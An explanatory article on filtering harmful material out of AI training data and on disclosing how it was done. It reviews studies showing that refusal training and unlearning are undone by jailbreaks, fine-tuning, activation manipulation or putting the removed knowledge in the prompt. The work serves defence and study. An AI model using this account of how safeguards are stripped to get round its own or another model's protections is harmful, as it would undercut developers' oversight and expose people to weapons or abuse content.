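# Curating training data to prevent harmful output, and documenting how it was done

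## What training data curation is, and who depends on it

Training data curation is choosing, removing and weighting the material that an AI model learns from. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the video generator Wan 2.1, described its curation for sexual content in one sentence of the model's technical report, which said that it had scored all the training data for such content and filtered it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counted search results for ten downloadable video models. The Wan 2.x family accounted for 40% of the results in sexually explicit Reddit communities, compared with 16% in general ones. Alibaba's sentence doesn't give people outside the company enough detail to work out why.

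Models of this kind learn from examples rather than following hand-written rules. During training, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model reproduces the patterns in a huge body of examples, called the corpus. Material in the corpus can therefore reappear, altered and recombined, in the model's output. This is why curators remove harmful material, and in work on AI safety "curation" mostly means this kind of removal.

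Archivists use "curation" more broadly, for managing a collection over its whole life. In one stage, "appraise and select", they follow a written policy to decide what to keep and what to discard. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) found that machine learning mostly lacks this stage, because many of its subfields try to collect as much data as possible. Safety filtering has reintroduced discarding, but often without a written policy.

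### How developers make a model, and where the choices fall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. Most of them involve decisions about data.

Developers collect training data by sending out crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. They also use ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, buy access to private data, and generate synthetic examples with earlier models. They first decide which sources to avoid. OpenAI (2025) describes avoiding access-restricted sources and sites that mainly aggregate personal information, then excluding websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. Website owners also have some influence. For example, OpenAI has designed its crawler to obey robots.txt, a file in which a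 site's owner lists what crawlers may not take.

Developers then clean the data by deleting duplicates and running filters over the rest. A filter is any rule or program that selects items to remove. It can be as simple as a list of banned web addresses or swear words. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most language model developers rely on simple filters like these, which remove only a small amount of harmful content. A more elaborate filter uses a classifier, a trained model that estimates how likely each item is to belong to a category such as "harmful".

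Someone has to choose the score above which a filter removes an item, and any choice will wrongly remove some harmless items (false positives) and wrongly keep some harmful ones (false negatives). Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 harmful pages and a filter removes 2,000 pages, 800 of them harmful. Its precision, the share of removed pages that were harmful, is 40%. Its recall, the share of harmful pages that it removed, is 80%. The developer has lost 1,200 harmless pages and left 200 harmful ones in the training data.

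Instead of removing a whole page, developers can redact part of it, for example by deleting a phone number and keeping the text around it. They also set how much each source contributes to the mixture, so they can make a kind of material rare without deleting it.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the corpus. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, so a bad filtering decision is expensive. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may learn that its curation failed only when a long run ends, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

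**Post-training.** Developers next train the model on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to make it follow instructions and refuse some requests. A post-training safeguard is any later training meant to make a model refuse or unlearn something it has already learned. This stage also adds new data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act for a model released that September, lists synthetic data, examples created by OpenAI and its vendors, and conversations that OpenAI may draw from users of ChatGPT and its other products, subject to their privacy settings. The people who filtered the original web crawl have not necessarily reviewed any of this data.

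**Release.** The developer builds the model into a product, often with a further filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can update that filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter, can't do either for copies already downloaded. Users of those copies can switch off the filter. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data that they choose themselves. Kamachee and colleagues describe one tool, DreamBooth, that needs only three to five photographs to teach an image model what a particular person looks like.

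### Removal for quality, for law and for safety

Developers remove data for different reasons, usually in the same pipeline. They remove low-quality data, such as spam, garbled text and pages repeated many times, to make the model better.

Developers remove other data because the law requires it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to hold or distribute, so a developer that finds it must remove it, whatever its effect on the model. Laws on personal data and copyright impose further duties, including honoring owners' opt-outs.

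Safety removals also cover material that a developer may lawfully keep but that could help a model do harm, such as legal pornography and some published virology. Researchers call the virology dual-use because the same information can help both vaccine makers and people who want to cause harm.

Developers' own documents combine these purposes. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers data quality, personal information and safety classifiers in one paragraph. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, has a section on safety filtering that consists of removing duplicates, scrubbing personal data and filtering out sexual content. The Beam developers leave detection tailored to individual harms for future work. One step can also serve more than one purpose. The developers removed duplicates for safety, because a model is more likely to memorize text that it sees repeatedly,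 but removing duplicates is also standard practice for improving data quality.

The purposes are still worth keeping apart, because they call for different tolerances of error. A developer filtering out CSAM will accept many false positives to avoid keeping one illegal image, but with dual-use science, each false positive may remove biology that would be useful to the model. A quality filter also can't replace a safety filter, because a clear, accurate laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen is excellent text by any quality measure. So when OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", a reader cannot tell how much was removed for each purpose.

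### What counts as harmful generation

Harmful generation means output that injures someone or gives real help to a person who intends to. Three examples recur in the research, and filtering affects them differently.

The most visible harmful outputs are intimate images of real adults who never consented and synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and removes CSAM, found more than 260 times as many photorealistic AI videos of child abuse in 2025 as in 2024, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. The count covers only what the foundation's analysts found, so it depends on how they searched as well as on how much of this material exists.

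Weapons knowledge means information that would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The evidence of actual harm is thinner here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also says it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still stop people who already have the information.

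Abusive text covers threats, slurs and harassment. Web corpora contain plenty of it, according to the review of earlier work in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering in open-weight language models. It is the hardest of the three categories to define item by item, because a history lesson that quotes propaganda contains the same abusive sentences as the propaganda.

These examples depend on different things in a model. Help with weapons depends mostly on knowledge, meaning the specific facts or skills the model has. Abuse depends more on tendency, meaning how the model is inclined to behave (called "propensity" in research papers), because almost any fluent model has the words for an insult. Explicit imagery is closer to the weapons case, because a model has to have learned what the images look like.

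### Who depends on the choices

A decision about the corpus affects people far from the company that made it, and most of them see very little of the data.

| Who | Part in the chain | What they can see of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Gathers web pages or lists of images | The raw collection, or only links to it |
| Model developer | Filters the corpus and trains the model | Everything it kept, and whatever it logged about the rest |
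| Downstream developer | Builds a product on a model that someone else trained | The published documentation |
| End user | Uses the product | The output |
| Person harmed | May never have used an AI product | The output, if they come across it |
| Investigator | Looks into a model or an incident, as a journalist or researcher | Published documents, open datasets, and answers that a company volunteers |
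| Regulator | Enforces the law | What the law requires companies to disclose, and answers to official questions |

Even developers at the top of the chain can lack information about their data. LAION, whose dataset was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, distributed captions and web addresses and left others to download the pictures. A developer that uses such a list has to establish provenance itself, meaning where each item came from and what happened to it on the way. It also has to write its own curation record of what it filtered, how it did so, how much it removed and how it checked the result.

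Very little of that record reaches a downstream developer. A company that wants to build a homework helper on GPT-6 Astra and needs to know what the model never learned will find one sentence on filtering in the training data passage of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It says the data went through OpenAI's processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". The card's safety overview links better behavior partly to the composition of the pretraining data, so OpenAI evidently thinks the choice of data matters. Its 2024 card for GPT-4o was more specific, listing CSAM, hateful content, violence and CBRN among the things it filtered out. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 introduces the training data with a mention of cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification".

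Documentation for open-weight models is also patchy, although developers lose control of these models once they release them. Casper and colleagues looked for safety-related data curation in the reports on ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The reports for six families mentioned it, in anything from about a sentence to a dedicated section, and some of those passages were about later training rather than the pretraining corpus. Casper and colleagues note that a missing mention does not prove a developer did no curation, but companies that build on the model have to guess whether it did.

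Under European privacy law, a person who has been harmed can ask a company to delete information about them, but they first have to know what the developer gathered, as Yacine Jernite argued in 2023 in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*. Jernite also described how the *Washington Post* analyzed C4, an open web corpus from Google, because it could not examine the corpus behind ChatGPT. Asking developers directly does not help much either. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to the developers of all ten video models in their study and received one brief reply.

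Regulators get more information, but in broad terms. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl as a source and gives the size of the corpus in wide bands (more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and more than a billion images). For illegal content, OpenAI lists measures that "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The summary gives no figures for how much each measure removed. Officials can learn more by asking. In reply to a US senator's letter, Amazon (2026) gave a count of the suspected CSAM it had removed before training and the share it had flagged by mistake.

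AI developers seem to be disclosing less overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of major developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40, and that companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Part of the fall may be because that edition added indicators and companies.

The kind of information a company releases also matters. The European Open Source AI Index distinguishes a list of data sources, which mainly helps people assess their rights, from the exact mixture, the filtering methodology and the full dataset. It describes the filtering methodology as most useful to outsiders who want to repeat the work and check it. A company can publish a long list of sources without disclosing what it removed.

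### Two claims about curation

Supporters of curation argue that removing harmful material addresses the cause of harmful output, while other safeguards address the symptoms. Casper and colleagues reason that models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Early image models offer some support for this. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for one version of Stable Diffusion, and people used that version far less for explicit content than the versions before and after it. OpenAI took a more modest view in the GPT-4o system card. It found that most effective mitigations come after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot address "nuanced and context-specific harms", and it treated filtering as one additional layer. How well filtering works depends largely on the type of harm and on whether a model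 can infer the missing material from what remains.

The other claim is that when a developer removes material without recording how, no one later in the chain can anticipate or prevent misuse. The lack of records already hampers research. Some studies have found filtering effective at limiting models' knowledge of biological weapons, and at least one has not. Casper and colleagues could not compare these studies precisely, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered.

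"Unable" may be too strong, however, because outsiders can test a finished model without knowing anything about its corpus, and a downstream company can add its own safeguards. Developers also have reasons to withhold information about their data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting trade secrets sometimes requires this, and Jernite also cites the fear of lawsuits over data of uncertain legality. Even a willing developer would struggle to describe trillions of words in one useful document. The claim therefore has to be tested against particular people and decisions, starting with what a downstream developer or an investigator would have done differently with the record.

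## Why removing harmful material should prevent harmful output

The claim that curation addresses the cause of harmful output applies mainly to harms that need a specific ability, such as help with a biological weapon. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A model's specific abilities come from its training data.
2. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining hide an ability more than they erase it.
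3. No prompt, however clever, can bring out an ability that a model never learned, and adding the ability back is costly.

If all three premises hold, a developer that removes the right documents before training gets protection that is harder to undo than any it could add later. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others.

### How a specific ability gets into a model

In pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. After each prediction, the training software computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. A model that trains on many articles about measles stores facts about measles,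 because weights that encode those facts predict the articles better. If no document mentions a fact, training does not push the weights toward storing it.

A model learns general skills such as grammar from almost every page, so a developer can't remove them by taking out some of the pages. Technical knowledge is easier to isolate. *Deep Ignorance* describes it as precise and drawn from a small subset of documents.

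A small amount of data can be enough to teach a model an ability, though. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter that misses short passages may therefore leave part of an ability in place. A model might also infer some of the removed material from related subjects that the developer kept, for example, virology from general biology.

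### Why later safeguards leave the ability in place

In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to such requests. These examples don't contradict the facts the model learned earlier, so it mostly retains them. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper, called the result a "wrapper" around abilities that only appear to have changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, discusses this idea and presents data filtering as one response to it.

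Users can get past the wrapper with a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model doesn't treat the request as one it should refuse. They can also fine-tune the model on new examples until an answer becomes more likely than a refusal.

Unlearning methods try to remove the ability itself. As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) retrains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random list, while other text produces roughly the same activations as before. Circuit breaking retrains the model so that the activations for harmful text point at right angles to their old direction, which is meant to scramble the information in them.

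Rathi and Radford argue that models aren't organized in a way that lets anyone cut out a single ability cleanly. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers applied unlearning methods to a model with 3 billion parameters until it answered none of the questions about a chosen set of facts correctly. They then fine-tuned it on a small share of those facts, and in the worst case its accuracy on the rest rose above 60%. The fine-tuning data did not include the rest, so the model had evidently kept them.

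Outsiders tend to test a method more harshly than its inventors do. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how well open-weight models withstand deliberate modification, describes the difference in results. Papers that propose a defense often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

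### Why this matters most for open-weight models

These weaknesses matter more for an open-weight model, whose users can fine-tune it, than for a hosted one, whose users can only send prompts. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, and this can accidentally weaken refusals and unlearning even when the documents are unrelated to the harmful subject.

The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model is therefore likely to reach open-weight models soon afterwards, unless their developers act to keep it out. If they filter harmful material out of the training data, every copy of the model lacks it, even when a user switches off other safeguards.

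Filtering training data may help with closed models too. *Deep Ignorance* points out that input filters will sometimes fail, and that a model whose ignorance of harmful material survives heavy tampering offers better evidence of safety than one that only refuses harmful requests.

### The main test

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from a public web corpus, and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in academic papers and instruction-style text. The models had the same architecture, settings and amount of training, but differed in whether a filter had first removed documents related to biological threats. Differences in what the models know should therefore come from the filtering.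 One training run used 128 specialized chips for about five days, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000, which helps explain why few groups outside companies do such experiments.

The filter relied mainly on a keyword list and added less than 1% to the training computation. The "strong" version removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the web documents. The "weak" version applied the same keyword filter to the web corpus but used a classifier in the last stage to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged.

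To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can publish their data and results. The benchmark is only a proxy because it tests knowledge of facts, not whether a model could help someone carry out a laboratory project.

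WMDP-Bio is also flawed because a model can do well by spotting patterns in how people write test questions, and filtering out knowledge won't remove that skill. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score 25%. The team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and that three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the answer options without the questions.

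The team made two cleaner versions. The first has 868 questions, after the team removed the 405 that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The second version has 1,076 questions and never shows the options together. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, corrects for the answer's length, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the options, many of the shortcuts no longer work.

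| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, 868 multiple-choice questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat proxy, answers scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
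| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

When the software scored answers one at a time, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance. The effect was smaller on multiple choice, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above, so filtering removed between 40% and 50% of the margin. The remaining points could come from shortcuts that survived the clean-up, documents the filter missed, or general biology knowledge. In a summary for EleutherAI's blog, *Deep Ignorance* describes its best filters as bringing the benchmark close to random chance, which fits the one-at-a-time scores better than the multiple-choice ones.

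The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer exam-style questions. To check this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, with the biology research removed. Both improved by about two points on the biothreat questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by under two points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter appears to raise the LAMBADA score by seven points, but the paper gives the unfiltered model's score as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another, so a gap of a few points on that test means little. These models are also weaker than other open models of their size. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, after the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the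 original WMDP-Bio.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, alone and with a form of adversarial training. As long as nobody tampered with the weights, these safeguards did about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice biothreat questions, and filtering gave lower scores when the software scored answers one at a time. On this evidence, a developer concerned only with ordinary prompts could reasonably choose either.

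### Ten thousand steps of further training

The safeguards differed much more when the team trained the models on the missing subject. It used 24,453 expert-selected papers, from the same body of work that the benchmark's questions were based on, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a little of this training. The filtered models improved too, but still ended noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. The longest attack that the team found in comparable earlier studies of open-weight models was 3,000 steps.

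A second experiment is better evidence that post-training hides abilities. The team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the biothreat scores of the model that relied on it rose again. Since the new text didn't teach the subject, the knowledge must already have been in the model. The scores of the models trained on filtered data did not change.

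Filtering did worse when the team manipulated the models' activations directly. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, although the manipulation failed when the software scored answers one at a time. The team suspects that the manipulation improved the models' test-taking shortcuts. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against this attack.

The team ran all of these attacks on its own method, and *TamperBench* finds that defenses look strongest when their own developers test them. The team acknowledges that other attacks might work better, and it published the models so that others can try.

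### What it costs to put an ability back

Filtering makes an ability hard to add back only if an attacker lacks something needed to retrain the model, such as computing power, expertise or suitable data.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* was cheap. The four runs took about 17 hours on two chips, so one run needs close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50. The filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one at the end of those runs. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests on protein models, however, about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model.

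*Deep Ignorance* accepts that computing isn't much of a barrier, since someone who can run 100 training steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. It expects suitable data to be harder to get. WMDP reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. *Deep Ignorance* leaves open how much effort such a dataset would need and how well training on it would work. It describes filtering as resistant to tampering rather than robust against it, and hopes that this is enough against people who have little data. A developer can weaken this protection by publishing what its filter removed, because others could train on that material. *Deep Ignorance* withheld its own removed data for this reason.

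Two studies that used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge suggest a smaller advantage. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered text, then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They did the same to a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method. At the largest size, the model trained without the medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to reach that level. A model trained with individual medical words and phrases removed, instead of whole documents, needed 13 times as many. The advantage of filtering over unlearning seems to depend heavily on how thorough the filter is.

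*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that even less training can undo document filtering. Its filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, caught up with the unfiltered model after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, compared with 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure. Both medical studies counted a model as recovered when its loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's. A model can lower that loss partly by picking up the vocabulary and style of such papers, whereas answering exam questions requires knowing facts.

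Glarou and Jaggi also tried to increase the amount of training a filtered model needs to catch up. At regular intervals during pretraining, they added steps that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The model needed about 2 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. They call even this amount small in absolute terms.

### When the prompt contains the answer

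A model that did not learn something in training can still use it if it appears in the prompt. To find out how much this matters, *Deep Ignorance* used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another AI model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract. Each model was tested once with only the question and once with the abstract in the prompt.

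The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract and almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. By design, the filter had left general skills intact, including the ability to find an answer in a passage. The premise that no prompt can bring out a missing ability therefore holds only for prompts that don't supply the missing knowledge. Many AI products now search the web and automatically add what they find to the prompt.

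The team notes that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without a model's help, so the extra danger may be limited. This is a fair point when one abstract answers the question, but a weaker one when the useful information is spread over many papers and the reader lacks the training to combine them. The team sees a possible benefit for closed models, because a developer could filter its model and then give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the missing material.

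Circuit breaking did better on this test. Models that used it mostly failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt, because the method disrupts the processing of the subject as well as the recall of facts. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more attacks than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

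The team also mixed deliberately wrong rewrites of the biology papers into the last stage of training, expecting them to push the models further from the truth. Instead, the filtered models' biothreat scores often went up. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject's concepts to guess better on the tests.

If developers have to combine filtering with refusal training, filtered models need to recognize requests they should refuse, even though they have never seen the filtered material. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their medical models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without individual medical words refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often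 as medical ones. Refusal training can therefore work on a filtered model, but whether the filter removes words or whole documents affects how well it works.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about CBRN weapons, then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. They reported that filtering cut performance on WMDP questions by 33%.

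Readers could easily take this to mean that the filtered model got a third fewer questions right. Accuracy actually fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is about three more wrong answers in every hundred questions. The 33% refers to accuracy above chance, which is 25% on questions with four options:

- Without filtering, the model beat chance by 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points.
- With filtering, it beat chance by 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points.
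- 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67, so the filtered model kept two thirds of the margin and lost one third.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, because a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of ±0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. Applying the same formula to the 868 multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one.

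Even the unfiltered model in this experiment knew little of the material tested. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer would score higher than either model did overall, and Chen and colleagues don't describe removing the questions that reward such shortcuts. Comparing the paired models still shows that the data had an effect, but the effect was small and the model was weak.

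The filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the removed material. Another filter setup added a second check by a larger model that had performed best in tests on labeled examples, but models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering lowers an ability only if it removes the right documents, and a good score on labeled examples doesn't guarantee that.

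Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or a helpful prompt would restore the lost performance, and they describe the model's size only as "medium".

### How far the results reach

Experiments support the premise that specific abilities come from training data. In models ranging from 61 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and in an Anthropic model of undisclosed size, removing documents on a subject lowered performance on that subject and left most other abilities intact. The reduction was often partial. Rathi and Radford found that it grew with model size, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

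The best-supported premise is that later safeguards hide abilities rather than remove them. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, abilities came back after training that didn't teach them, which is hard to explain unless the models had kept them all along.

The evidence on the last premise is mixed. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, prompts that didn't supply the missing knowledge brought out little of it, and filtering lasted much longer than circuit breaking. But prompts that contained the knowledge worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. The effort needed to restore an ability ranges from trivial to substantial, depending mostly on the attacker's data and how one measures recovery.

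All of these models are small compared with the ones people now use. The most relevant result at larger scale comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, though it still beat its predecessor.

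Removing the material had a measurable effect at that scale, but it left most of the ability in place. One likely reason is that much of hacking relies on general programming skill, which a model can learn without documents about hacking. Another is the stage at which Moonshot intervened. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company cleaned the mid-training data, which a model sees after the main web corpus, and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The model could still have learned about hacking from the web corpus if that material remained there. Moonshot also had to decide where hacking ends and ordinary programming begins, and removing more material might have lowered the score further but weakened coding skills it wanted to keep.

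## Deciding what to remove, and how broadly

Before building a filter, a curator has to decide where harmful material ends and useful material begins, as Moonshot did for hacking. The downside of drawing that line broadly varies so much between kinds of harm that no single policy suits them all.

### Illegal images and the legal ones around them

Removing CSAM involves no trade-off, because a model loses nothing of value without it. In *Safety by Design* (2025), the child-safety organization Thorn advises developers to remove CSAM from training sets with purpose-built detection tools and to document the child-safety rules their teams follow.

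Removing images of child sexual abuse may not be enough. An image model learns many concepts separately, such as a person's age, a setting or a style of lighting, and can combine them in ways that no training image showed, as when it draws an astronaut on a horse. A model trained on legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children might therefore produce abuse images even though its corpus contained none. To prevent this, a developer has to keep the two kinds of legal material out of the same corpus, by excluding adult sexual content from a general-purpose model's training data or images of children from the training data of a model meant to produce adult content.

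Researchers can't lawfully test this on abuse images, but an experiment with legal images supports the concern. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model several times on about 8 million images, changing only the share that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. The unsafe label covered nudity, violence, hate, weapons and several other categories. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to draw out unsafe content.

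When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated images were too. That share fell to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, the natural rate in the corpus, and was still 16.6% with no flagged images. Ordinary prompts produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training data.

The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images made 20.6% of output unsafe when the corpus held 8 million images and 26.2% when it held 1 million. A developer that filters its corpus and then doubles it with unfiltered data therefore gains little safety from the filtering.

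Friedrich and colleagues tested simple explanations for the 16.6%. To check whether the classifier had missed unsafe images, they removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, and the rate fell only to 13.6%. Because the training images were AI-generated, they also tried 1.5 million real web images, and the rate rose to 23.1%. They concluded that the model can compose unsafe images from individually safe ones, but they did so by ruling out alternatives, without tracing any particular combination. Their unsafe categories also include weapons and disasters, which a model could probably learn to depict from news photographs alone.

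Using a different text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use, also reduced the rate of unsafe output without any change to the images. With an encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings, the model with no flagged images produced 9.6% unsafe output. Further training on a small set of entirely safe pictures raised the original model's rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. A developer can therefore lose much of the benefit of careful filtering at a later stage.

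### What a broad image filter did to women

A filter can also remove too much, and may remove more of some kinds of content than others. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* is an early public account of this problem, from work on an image generator released in 2022. OpenAI trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content among hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set them to catch as much as possible, reasoning that it could always train a model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

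OpenAI tested the filters on an earlier model, GLIDE, training one copy on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended. But when OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

OpenAI measured the effect of filtering its training data by counting words in the captions before and after. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent, and "man" only 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes for the difference. The original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased themselves.

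OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance from filtering by changing how much each remaining image counted in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog. Counting the loss on each dog picture twice makes the model learn as if the numbers were equal again.

Real images don't come sorted into neat groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives an image a probability *P* of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is:

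*w* = *P* / (1 − *P*)

An image with a *P* of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. In the pet example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so *P* for a dog is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6 and its weight is 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat a weight of 0.75, so a dog counts twice as much as a cat.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude. If it had learned to reproduce the filter exactly, it would have given every surviving image the same weight and corrected nothing. A cruder one detects broad categories that the filter has made less common, such as pictures of women.

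After reweighting, both words were within 1% of their original frequency in the captions. But this only restored the balance of the unfiltered data, which already favored men as CEOs. Reweighting also couldn't recover the variety of the removed pictures, because it only gave the remaining ones more weight. The problem persisted with the next model, since OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again pointed to sexualized images of women in datasets and to biases the filtering classifier may have learned.

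### Toxic text and the case for keeping some of it

For text, a curator also has to ask whether the harm depends on what the model knows or on how it tends to behave. Removal works best for precise knowledge, as the biothreat filter in *Deep Ignorance* showed. For tendencies such as toxicity, two studies from 2025 found that removing the bad examples can backfire.

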